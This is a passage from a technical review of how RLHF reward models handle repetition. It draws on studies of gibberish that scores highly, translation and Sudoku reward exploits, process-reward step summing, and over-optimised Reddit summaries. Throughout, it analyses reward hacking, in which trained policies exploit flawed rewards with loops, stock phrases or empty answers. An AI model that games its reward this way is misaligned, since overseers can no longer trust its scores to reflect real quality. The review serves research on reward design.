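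In the duplication test by Wu and colleagues, the accuracy of version 0.2 of this reward model fell from 79% to 64% when the better answer copied text from the prompt. So the effect of a copy on the score seems to depend on what the answer copies and what the prompt says about it.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) search outside natural language for text that scores highly. A model generates tokens, a fixed mapping replaces each token with another, and the reward model scores the result. In one version, the mapping is a random permutation of the vocabulary, which turns sensible sentences into nonsense. Reinforcement learning trains the model to find the nonsense that scores highest.

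The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It gave GPT-5's reference answers an average of 17.48 points. The permuted texts averaged −18.15 before the search and 43.78 after it. All 800 sampled texts scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. One of them repeated programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages, where the prompt called for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, gave its permuted texts an average of 14.81 points, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

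Sequences of random tokens scored −3.42 on the main target, which shows that it does not give high scores to all nonsense. But random tokens contain little repetition, so this baseline cannot show how much of the high score comes from the repeats. A better control would keep the same fragments and remove the duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the score builds up with length, using texts from another version of the attack. They cut these texts off at 256-token intervals and scored each shortened text. The shortest scored below zero. The average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped to more than 30 at the full 2,048. The shortened texts may have scored so low because the search had only received scores for complete texts. In this test, the scores of short samples did not predict the score at full length.

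### When repetition lowers the score

In these tests, reward models most clearly penalized verbatim repeats in otherwise ordinary text, such as a copied reply or a repeated sentence in a plain explanation. Human comparisons are likely to include such answers, mostly as the rejected answer. Reworded repeats look more like new content, and the training pairs probably don't contain the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

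Reward models do not always penalize repetition in ordinary text. In translation experiments by Pang and colleagues, the learned score failed to penalize repetitive translations. A general preference for longer answers can also outweigh a small deduction for padding.

### Why a fixed score does not settle what training will do

A looping answer that scores −2 still has a positive advantage if the other answers to the same prompt score −3, so training can reinforce loops even when they receive low scores. This is most likely on prompts that the policy handles badly.

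Conversely, a text with a very high score has no effect on training if the policy never samples it. The KL penalty also reduces the net reward for some high-scoring texts. The permuted gibberish scored about 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers, but the search ran without a KL penalty. Suppose a policy in an ordinary run learned to write such text with near certainty, and the reference model gave each new token a probability of one in a million. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for each new token would be 0.05 × ln 1,000,000, or 0.69 points, so 38 tokens would cancel the gain. The penalty would be smaller for repeats inside the text.

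The way a training run combines scores can turn a penalty for repetition into a reward. Yin and colleagues train their reward model on the average of the segment scores, but their policy maximises the sum. If an answer has four segments that score 2 points each, adding three repeats that score 0.5 each lowers the average from 2 to 1.36 but raises the sum from 8 to 9.5. The reward model would correctly rank the repetitive answer lower, but training would still push the policy to repeat itself.

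Their method guards against this by subtracting the typical score at each position in an answer and dividing by the typical spread there. If the typical score and spread were both 1, each repeat would contribute −0.5 and the sum would fall from 4 to 2.5. Without this normalisation, the trained policy's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark averaged 2,446 characters instead of 2,257. Using one average and one spread for all positions gave 2,420, so adjusting for position seems to matter.

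The policy also depends on how a segment's reward is assigned to its tokens. The standard method divides the reward evenly among them. Yin and colleagues tested two alternatives. Answers averaged 2,666 characters when one token received the whole reward and the others received zero, and 1,795 when every token received the full amount. They found that long texts in training usually contained some segments with very negative scores, which the first alternative diluted and the second amplified.

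The token-level model's high scores inside repeated sentences also did not lead to longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, policies trained with token-level rewards wrote shorter answers than those trained with segment-level rewards for all three starting models. For one of them, the averages were 1,940 and 2,257 characters. Average length is a poor measure of repetition and could hide occasional loops, but frequent loops that ran to the length limit would probably have raised it.

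## Training experiments in which repetition rose or fell with the reward

Tests on fixed texts measure how a reward model scores repetition, and training runs show whether the policy then repeats itself more. Pang and colleagues did several training runs with small models. The run that produced the "and then, you know" translation used BLEURT as its reward, a metric that compares a translation with a human reference and predicts how an expert would rate it.

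### A translator trained on expert ratings

The policy was a German-to-English translation model with 39.5 million parameters. It first learned from about 160,000 translated passages by next-token prediction, then trained by reinforcement learning with a small version of BLEURT, of about 30 million parameters, as the reward. The algorithm was REINFORCE, which weights each token's update by its advantage and has no clipping. A KL penalty, with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, kept the policy close to the model from the first stage. Reinforcement learning improved the metric it optimized, raising the BLEURT score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5.

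BLEURT was trained on 247,157 rated translations. Only 58 of them (about 0.02%) had a three-token repetition rate above 0.4, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. BLEURT therefore had almost no examples from which to learn how to score long, repetitive translations.

Pang and colleagues examined only inputs longer than 180 tokens. On these, the policy's repetition rate climbed well above the human translators' 0.12 during training, and BLEURT rose with it. The run with a KL coefficient of 0.05 had the best validation score. Over its first 45,000 steps, translations with a repetition rate above 0.4 received an average reward of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those below 0.2. The researchers conclude that the reward did not discourage repetition and that the policy exploited this.

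The comparison of averages is weak evidence because it pools 45,000 steps over which both scores and repetition were rising. Highly repetitive translations probably came mostly from later steps, when the policy's translations scored better in general. Suppose ordinary translations averaged 41.3 in the first half of the period and 43.3 in the second, in equal numbers, for an overall average of 42.3. If all the highly repetitive translations came from the second half, their average of 42.7 would be 0.6 points below that of ordinary translations from the same half. So BLEURT may have penalised repetition slightly. Comparing translations of the same inputs at the same step would show whether it did.

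Long inputs were also rare in training. Each point on the paper's chart covers 3,000 steps and at least 140 translations of long inputs. If 140 is near the typical number, the policy translated a long input about once every 20 steps, and nearly all the updates came from shorter inputs. Some of the repetition on long inputs may therefore be a side effect of those updates and not something that was directly rewarded.

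The KL result needs similar caution, because a coefficient is only large or small relative to the scale of the reward. The paper reports that repetition remained a problem even for large coefficients, and notes elsewhere that a well-known RLHF project used 0.001. BLEURT's raw scores run roughly from 0 to 1, and the figures above look like those scores times 100. If training used the multiplied scores, then by the formula for the penalised optimum, a gap of 0.4 points at a coefficient of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a highly repetitive translation by about 3,000. If training used the raw scores, the gap is 0.004 and the odds rise by only 8%, which is far too little to explain the growth in repetition and makes the side effect the likelier cause.

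No run in this experiment paired the same policy with a reward that penalised repeats, so the role of BLEURT's failure to penalise repetition is only inferred. Pang and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist under reasonable settings, and they leave open how easily the failures arise. They argue that the choice of algorithm matters little, because PPO can keep the reward from collapsing but cannot make high-scoring text good.

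It is unclear whether the result carries over to large language models. The team cites earlier work on traffic control and other simulated tasks in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. But *Wait, Wait, Wait...* found that larger models within a family loop less to begin with. When a policy seldom loops, the reward has less looping to reinforce.

### How a scorer fails outside its training data

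It is hard to control what a scorer has seen when working with natural text, so Pang and colleagues built a version of the problem out of Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The policy, a network of 43,000 parameters, receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a 9×9 grid and fills in the rest. The reward is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid is valid.

In one version, all 400,000 grids used to train the classifier ended in 1. The classifier reached 96.5% accuracy on held-out grids of the same sort. It misclassified one in 1,000 invalid grids as valid when they ended in 1, but 659 in 1,000 when they ended in another digit. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid.

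This is the closest the paper comes to demonstrating the mechanism proposed for BLEURT. The researchers chose which examples to leave out, and the reward failed on them. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the failure because the held-out data lacked the same kind of examples.

A few wrong labels can do as much damage as missing ones. In another version, the team trained the classifier on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right.

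Those 500 grids were 0.05% of the training data, about twice the share of highly repetitive translations in BLEURT's training data. A few repetitive texts with overly high ratings could in principle train a reward model to score repetition itself highly. The Sudoku case is extreme, though, because the digit 7 predicted the wrong label perfectly, and nothing suggests that the 58 repetitive translations had consistently high ratings.

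A gap in a reward model's training data does not always lead to repetition. The same team trained a summariser with 406 million parameters to write a single summary faithful to every article in a group. The reward came from a classifier trained on human judgments of faithfulness, and the shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer. A near-empty summary contradicts nothing in the articles, so nothing in it would count as unfaithful. Which way a policy drifts depends on which outputs the reward model favours among those unlike the rated examples, and on what the policy already tends to write.

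### Word-level scores and the ellipsis

BLEURT gives each translation one score, but in a second translation experiment, from Chinese to English, Pang and colleagues rewarded each token separately. Expert annotators had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each of a set of translations. A scorer trained on these marks predicted whether each token lay outside any error, and that prediction was the token's reward. The translation model had 82.6 million parameters and was trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

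Annotators had left 98.3% of the ellipses in this data unmarked. The scorer accordingly gave "..." a reward close to 1 throughout training, and the share of sampled translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, a measure of quality that counts the n-grams a translation shares with a human reference, fell from 23.1 on the validation set before reinforcement learning to 21.0 or lower in every run.

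Translators generally use an ellipsis where the source calls for one, so annotators rarely have reason to mark one as an error. The scorer seems to have learned that ellipses are correct without learning where they belong. Summing the token rewards makes this worse, because an extra token with a reward near 1 raises the total wherever it appears.

This scorer had access to the whole translation because the team had removed the restriction that hides later tokens from a left-to-right reward model. It still overrated the ellipsis, so missing context does not explain the error.

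The ellipsis is a stock phrase, not a loop. Its spread shows that a learned reward can push a fixed piece of text into answers to unrelated inputs. The choice of text depends partly on chance, since other runs converged on "conduct" or "in accordance with". "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data, and about 95% of its occurrences were unmarked. Pang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that suppressing particular tokens would cause the policy to converge on others, which may be harder to spot.

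### A scorer that had learned to avoid repetition

A reward that penalizes repetition can also fail. A valid Sudoku never repeats a digit within a row, so a repeat in the last row proves a grid invalid, but a grid with no repeat there can still be invalid. For a third Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, and 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeat in the last row. The classifier could score almost perfectly by checking only that row for repeats. Its accuracy on test data was 99.9%.

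The policy's grids from the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning show what the classifier had learned.

| Policy's grid | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine numbers | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat in the last nine numbers | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Invalid grids without a repeat scored 0.313 points higher than invalid grids with one. Valid grids without a repeat scored only another 0.016 points higher, about a twentieth as much. Repetition accordingly became rare, appearing in about 9% of the grids, but 92.8% of the unrepetitive grids were wrong.

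A falling repetition rate is therefore poor evidence that the answers are getting better, and the same is true for any reward that depends heavily on one easily detected fault. In the bottom row of the table, the classifier gave grids with repeats an average of 0.670. It still rated them more likely valid than not, although it had learned from hundreds of thousands of grids that repeats make a grid invalid. The policy's mistakes evidently did not look like those in the training data, and even a well-learned penalty for repetition applied to them only partly.

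### Does rewarding length produce repetition?

A policy can easily write more by repeating itself, so a reward for length might cause loops. Learned reward models often favour longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

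To see how much of the policy's gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. For WebGPT, improvement within bins made up only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from writing longer answers. Improvement within bins made up 27% of the gain for RLCD and 53% for Stack.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

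$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length. The reward rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate. They trained one policy with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04) and one without. The percentages below show how often a panel of language-model judges preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting model.

| Data | Target length | Starting length | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
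|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 156 | 100 | 118 tokens, 56% | 167 tokens, 53% |
| Stack | 250 | 203 | 252 tokens, 59% | 248 tokens, 58% |
| RLCD | 120 | 59 | 98 tokens, 64% | 163 tokens, 51% |

With the penalty, a reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward models, whose policies won 58%, 58% and 63%. Longer text alone does not explain this, because when the team sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the RLCD answers averaged 117 tokens and won only 52%.

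They suggest that repetitive, pathological answers would probably lie far from the starting model, so the KL penalty may have forced the policy to reach the target length with descriptive text. The RLCD result without the penalty is compatible with this. The average of 163 tokens overshot the target by a third, and an answer of that length gets a reward of only 0.64, compared with 0.82 for an answer of 98 tokens. A minority of answers that looped until the length limit would raise the average in this way, but so would a general drift towards long answers. The comparison includes lengths and win rates but not repetition rates, so the link to loops remains a hypothesis. It also assumes that repetition incurs a large KL penalty, but a loop that has already started may incur very little.

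In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, repetition fell under a reward that included length. The study trained mathematical models with GRPO and no answer key. A program checked whether the answer followed the standard format of a mathematical solution, worth 1 point, and added a term for length. If $x$ is the answer's length as a share of the maximum, the length term with the default settings is

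$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-2x)^2, & x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - 2(2x-1)^2, & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

It peaks at 1 for an answer of half the maximum length, drops to 0.5 at three quarters and reaches −1 at the maximum. An answer in the wrong format never scores above 0. A loop that runs to the maximum length without giving a proper final answer therefore gets −1, the lowest possible score.

The length term probably contributed little to the early drop in repetition. Over the first 15 steps, which the study calls format learning, a policy rewarded only for format gained as much accuracy as one rewarded for correct answers. Since the starting model mainly repeated the command that boxes a final answer, learning to finish a solution properly would remove much of the repetition even without the length term. The KL penalty cannot explain the drop either. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and since the reference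 model was also repetitive, a stronger penalty would have tended to preserve the repetition.

The study also tried a length term that kept rising up to the length limit. Answers quickly approached the limit and the software began cutting them off, though the extra text may not have been repetition. The result shows why the upper half of the default formula penalizes long answers. Without that penalty, a loop that fills the available space loses no reward for its length, and only the format check can lower its reward.

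A reward for length can therefore lead to repetition, but whether the policy adds length by repeating itself or in some other way depends on the other reward terms and on the starting policy. All of these length rewards were formulas. A reward model that has learned from human preferences to score longer outputs higher may also score repetition itself higher or lower, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects.

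### Rubric rewards from a language-model judge

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in a story-writing policy before and after training. Repetition rose under one way of using a rubric and fell under another. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The reward came from a frozen copy of the same model, prompted to judge stories on criteria such as plot coherence, pacing and originality. No human preferences entered the reward, so the results apply to this judge and not to human raters.

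In the baseline method, the judge scores each story from 0 to 1 using the whole rubric. In the new method, the judge compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight stories per prompt, a story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.

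| Policy | N-gram repetition score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 |
| Single score for the whole rubric | 13.58 |
| Pairwise comparisons with a growing rubric | 7.52 |

Repetition rose by 18% under the single score and fell by 35% under the new method. The paper does not define the underlying values, which come from a public tool called slop-score. They are probably not percentages, since the page for a similarly named tool, skills.sh's *slop-score*, shows a sample n-gram repetition score of 124.6. It is also unclear whether the score counts repeats within a story or phrases that recur across stories, so it could reflect loops, stock phrases or both. The table gives one value per policy with no measure of spread, so the rise of about two points is hard to judge.

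Motwani and colleagues interpret the rise in repetition as reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a judge that is insensitive to repeated wording. Other results also suggest reward hacking. Under the single score, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum while the win rate against the starting model on a fiction benchmark did not consistently improve, and some stories contained stray symbols or non-English tokens. But an insensitive judge only fails to penalize repetition. Showing that the reward drove the increase would require evidence that the judge scored repetitive stories higher than others for the same prompt.

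A loss of randomness could produce the same rise in repetition. The entropy of the policy's next-token predictions fell to 73% of its starting value under the single score and stayed at 93% under the new method. Less randomness tends to mean more repetition whatever the reward, as in the sampling tests by Holtzman and colleagues. The judge may have rewarded a narrow style of story, with the extra repetition as a by-product.

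The comparison tests the reward scheme only as a whole, because the pairwise comparisons, the criterion-by-criterion judging and the growing rubric were all introduced together. The starting model and training prompts stayed the same. The learning rate may also have differed, because the team kept the best of nine values for the baseline but used a fixed value for their own method.

The researchers also trained versions of the method with parts removed. On the fiction benchmark, the version with pairwise comparisons but no growing rubric won 69.6% of the time against the starting model, the version with a growing rubric and absolute scores won 55.7%, and the full method won 73.9%. Without the growing rubric, entropy dropped to 83% of its starting value within 300 steps. These results suggest that pairwise comparison raised the win rate more than the growing rubric did, and that the rubric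 helped preserve variety. The paper gives no repetition scores for the partial versions, so either part could be responsible for the drop to 7.52.

Unlike in the Sudoku experiment, less repetition accompanied better output by an independent standard. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the full method's story to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition. The closest ones cover prose style and fresh ideas, and they come into use in the last 200 steps of a 1,300-step run.

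The full method also had no KL penalty. When the team added one, the win rate on the fiction benchmark fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the starting model. The starting model scored 11.51 for repetition, so the penalty could have limited the rise in repetition under the single score but would have worked against the fall to 7.52.

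## A training collapse logged step by step

Cheng and colleagues recorded the length, repetition and reward of a policy's answers at each step of a training run in which loops took over within a few updates. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, trained in this run to solve competition mathematics. Step-by-step records can show how repetition began to rise, while comparing the policy before and after training shows only whether it rose.

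### Which rewards the run used

The team trained this policy with two rewards. A process reward model scored each step of every answer, and the team doubled these scores for this run. On about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, a program also compared the final answer with a known solution and gave 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.

The process reward model (PRM) had learned from PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. They judged whether the steps were correct, not which answer they would rather read. According to the model's description page, *PURE's PRM based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B* (PURE is the team's method), training counted neutral steps as positive. A step that correctly repeats an earlier one contains no error, so the reward model probably had few examples that taught it to penalize repetition.

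Each update used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 problems. On average, only about 51 of them were for problems with a known solution. For those answers, the program's contribution to the advantage of every token was the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same problem. If three of the other seven were correct, each token of a correct answer got 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, including the tokens of any loop after the solution.

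Little else restrained the policy. The KL coefficient was 0.001, so at the penalised optimum, a reward gap of 0.01 points in favour of looping would multiply the odds of looping by about 22,000. PPO's clipping had no effect because it acts only once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the answers, and the team made a single update per batch.

### From step 360 to step 380

The team tracked loops with the clip ratio, which is the share of answers cut off at the limit of 8,192 tokens, and with the suffix-based repetition score. The score comes from a function in Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project on training reasoning models. The function adds up the overlaps between alphabetically neighbouring suffixes and divides by the total length of all the suffixes. For an answer of $n$ characters,

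$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{n(n+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \text{overlap}_i$$

If an answer ends in a verbatim loop that fills a share $f$ of the text, its score is roughly $f^2$. The threshold of 0.2 for a "highly repetitive" answer therefore corresponds to a loop that fills about 45% of the text. An answer that loops for its last quarter scores only about 0.06.

Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training continued normally. No correct answer had reached the length limit or scored above 0.2 for repetition. At step 361, some correct answers reached the limit and some scored above 0.2. An answer can loop until the software cuts it off and still count as correct if it states the right result before the loop starts. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. For both correct and wrong answers, length, the share cut off at the limit and the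 share that were highly repetitive kept rising until about step 380.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to repeat itself within five updates. The change may have been less sudden than it appears, because milder loops in correct answers could have spread before step 361 without reaching the 0.2 threshold. The toy model of looping also predicts slow growth followed by fast growth when loops start out rare.

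The team then tried giving highly repetitive correct answers 0 points instead of 1, but training still collapsed. The policy now repeated its content in near-synonyms, which the suffix score does not detect. Even smaller changes would escape detection. By the formula above, an 8,000-character answer that repeats one 100-character sentence with a different number in each copy would score only about 0.01, because every overlap ends at the next number.

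### Adding up the step scores or taking the lowest

A process reward model produces many scores per answer, and training needs a rule for turning them into credit for each step. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$ and the answer has $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i$$

(A discount factor can reduce the weight of later steps, but it is left out here.) Under the minimum rule that Cheng and colleagues propose, the lowest-scoring step, $w$, determines the credit:

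$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer has four steps that score 0.9, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8. The sum is 1.9 and the minimum is −0.4. If the policy adds three sentences that restate the problem, each scoring 0.9, the minimum stays at −0.4 but the sum rises to 4.6. A reward based on the sum therefore more than doubles, even though the answer still contains the same mistake.

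Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in a blog post about the method that people already use the minimum or the product of the step scores to choose the best of several finished answers. They rejected the product because the negative scores of two bad steps would multiply to a positive number, and because the product shrinks towards zero in long answers.

An earlier experiment gave evidence that summing step scores can reward repetition. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a correctness reward plus the summed scores of a process reward model. The policy began to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such answer received a total reward of 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a correct result adds only 5, so the answer must have had more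 than 140 steps. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the data, compared with 30.6% for a policy trained on correctness alone.

They also took correct solutions and inserted copies of an intermediate step. The summed reward rose well above that of the original solution, showing directly that this reward favoured repetition. The reward model's training labels came from automatic continuations rather than human raters. A step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. Repeating a valid step does not prevent a continuation from succeeding, so the model could hardly learn from these labels to penalise repetition.

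In Cheng and colleagues' own runs, the sum produced a different failure. One training answer had three steps of planning followed by six steps of faulty calculation. The sum gave the first planning step a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07, so the policy learned to write outlines without doing the calculations. The minimum rule gave all nine steps negative credit, with the lowest value at the first wrong step.

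The table compares the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before training. The runs with all 8,000 solutions come from *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records.

| Credit rule | Problems with a known solution | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | None | About 30% at step 80 | Collapse at about step 25 |
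| Sum | 800 | About 30% at step 80 | Collapse at about step 25 |
| Sum | 8,000 | 51.2% | Stable |
| Minimum | None | 49.3% | Useless short answers from step 270 |
| Minimum | 800 | 53.3% | Stable for 500 steps |
| Minimum | 8,000 | 50.9% | No collapse reported |

The minimum rule prevented the early collapse when few or no solutions were available. The sum worked just as well when every problem had a solution, so it is dangerous mainly when the process reward model provides most of the reward. Except for the two collapsed runs, the accuracies are for the best version saved during training, so they may not reflect a later decline.

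*PRPO* (2026), a paper on combining step scores with final-answer rewards, states that taking the minimum resolves the collapse of training on process rewards alone but discards most of the information in the step scores. The table supports only part of the first claim. Without known solutions, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scored such a step highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score could not reflect that no solution would follow.

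Gao and colleagues limited the total reward in other ways. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never add reward. Their Delta rule rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, so the intermediate scores cancel and the total equals the first step's score. With both rules, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly above the 30.6% from the correctness reward alone. Subtracting a fixed amount per step was less effective, because each copy of a high-scoring step could still score more than the amount subtracted.

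### What caused the collapse

The logged run on Qwen2.5-7B already used the minimum rule, so summed step scores cannot explain its collapse. Cheng and colleagues blame the repetitive answers that the program marked correct, which they call pseudo-positive samples. These answers first appeared four steps before the collapse, which fits that explanation. Each one could also have a large effect if the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, because an answer of 8,192 tokens would then count as much as 16 answers of 512 tokens.

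But the program rewarded only about a tenth of the answers, about 256 over the five updates, while the process reward model scored all 2,560. The team's charts may also count answers as correct when the program's verdict wasn't used in training, as they do for the runs without known solutions. If so, some of the pseudo-positive samples received no reward from the program.

Removing the point for these answers did not prevent the collapse. The policy may have replaced verbatim loops with reworded ones that still earned the point, as the team believes. The process rewards also stayed in place and could have sustained the repetition by themselves.

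The process rewards could have contributed, although the paper doesn't test this. Steps after the worst one get zero credit, and training then subtracts a baseline computed from the other answers to the same problem. If those answers have negative credit, the baseline is negative, so a loop that follows the worst step ends up with a slightly positive advantage. This could help explain why wrong answers were already long and repetitive before step 360.

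The other possibility concerns correct answers. In practice, the team approximates the minimum with a weighted sum in which low scores count most:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

With $T = 0.1$, the value the team used, an answer with one step at 0.8 and three at 0.9 totals about 0.85. Five more steps at 0.9 raise the total to about 0.87, even though the true minimum is still 0.8. The gain is small and levels off below 0.9, but it could matter with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

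At step 365 of the logged run, the rewards fell together with accuracy. A policy that exploits a flawed reward normally raises that reward while its answers get worse. In the sum-rule runs, for instance, the total process reward was still climbing at step 300, when almost no answers were correct. So in the logged run, the policy had not simply found a kind of answer that scored better. Its loops had spread to cases where they did not raise the reward, perhaps because a few large updates changed its behaviour on all problems at once.

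One log is enough to establish the order of events, as far as its measures can detect them, but not whether repetitive correct answers started the collapse or were an early sign of looping that was already spreading for another reason. The doubled process rewards may also have caused it. With normal process rewards, the same method brought Qwen2.5-7B to an average accuracy of 47.6%, and the team reports no such collapse. But that accuracy is for the best saved version, and a single run with doubled rewards could also have collapsed by chance. The team saved a copy of the policy every 50 steps, so restarting several times from step 350, with a different reward removed or reduced each time, would test these explanations directly. For now, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that neither reward penalised repetition strongly enough to stop it.

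### A run frozen by equal rewards

Loops can also take over when the reward clearly favours short answers. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post about a small experiment, describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was a rule with no learned component:

$$R(y) = -\,\big|20 - \text{number of characters in } y\big|$$

A summary of exactly 20 characters gets 0 points, and one of 50 characters gets −30. Less than 1% of the way through the training data, the policy was filling every summary with random numbers up to the 256-token limit. Each summary was 256 characters long and scored −236.

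All eight answers in a group now scored −236, about as low as the length limit allowed. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so every advantage was zero and the reward no longer changed the policy.

Only the KL penalty still had an effect. The policy had moved far from the reference model during the collapse, and the penalty brought the divergence down to about 0.05. The answers stayed just as long. This is probably because the reference model also gives more digits a high probability after a long string of them, so the two models can assign similar probabilities to almost every token of a useless answer.

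The post does not explain why the answers grew longer. The rule gave longer answers lower scores throughout, so the cause cannot be a reward that favored repetition. An unstable early update is more likely. The post suggests a larger model, a stronger KL penalty or a lower length limit, but does not report testing any of them. A single shorter answer would have been enough to restart learning in its group. At 100 characters, it would have scored −80 against −236 for the other seven, giving it a strongly positive advantage. The reward curve stayed flat for the rest of the run, which suggests that the policy almost never wrote a shorter answer.

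## Reports from published and open RLHF runs

Most of the training runs described so far came from researchers studying how rewards fail. Teams building working models sometimes run into repetition too, and a few have published reports of it. These reports cover larger models and more realistic reward data, but they usually include only a handful of samples and an untested explanation.

### Summaries with the same ending

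In 2020, OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. It trained a reward model on human comparisons of pairs of summaries, then used PPO to train the policy against it. The paper's appendix prints eight summaries from an over-optimised policy, one trained so far against a reward model that higher scores no longer meant better summaries.

One post is about a landlord who won't repair a fridge, and another is about a roommate who secretly charges a guest rent. The fridge summary has 32 words, and 23 of them appear in the same order in the roommate summary. All eight summaries contain "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoghtwise" (written as two words in half of them) and "pls". Five end with "pls halp".

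These are stock phrases rather than loops, because no summary repeats a two-word sequence. The n-gram repetition rate within each summary is therefore zero for every n above 1.

OpenAI judged that the summaries, though long and poor, still gave the rough gist of the posts. That is true of the summary of the fridge post, but doubtful for another post. Its human-written summary describes a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, while the policy's summary describes an employee who postpones a replacement. The template also seems to add facts, since six of the eight summaries mention an attempted compromise and none of the human-written ones do.

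Another test in the appendix suggests where the pleas for help came from. The researchers took human-written summaries of posts from a subreddit for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, compared with about 26% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The over-optimised policy had trained against a reward model of the smaller size. About two thirds of the project's posts concerned relationships, where posters often do want advice, so a good summary would often include a closing request. The reward model may have learned to reward the request whether or not it fits, which would explain "pls halp" but not "thoghtwise".

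The reward model also had little experience of text from a heavily trained policy. It learned from 47,145 comparisons, and only about 2,600 of them (5.5%) included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy had a KL divergence of just 1.8 from its starting model. Some other comparisons used the best-scoring of up to 63 sampled summaries, which corresponds to a divergence of 3.2 at most. Policies trained against this reward model later went much further:

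| KL coefficient $\beta$ | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the KL coefficient increased the policy's distance from the starting model fivefold. At a distance of 19.0, the policy's text differed from the starting model's far more than any text the reward model had learned to score. OpenAI later narrowed this gap by collecting labels on such outputs. The samples come without the over-optimised policy's divergence or KL coefficient, and without a count of how often each phrase appeared across a larger set.

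The project's reward models did respond to repetition within a summary. Given a post's title and the same title written twice, the smaller model scored the single copy higher 84.6% of the time. The larger model did so only 58.4% of the time, although it had been better at rejecting the pointless question. Length may explain its weaker result, since a doubled title is closer to the length of a normal summary.

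But even a perfect score on that test would not have prevented the stock phrases, because a reward model scores each answer without access to the policy's other answers. If "pls halp" slightly raises the score of most summaries, training will push it into most summaries, and the reward model will not lower their scores as the phrase becomes more common.

### Code-block marks in place of answers

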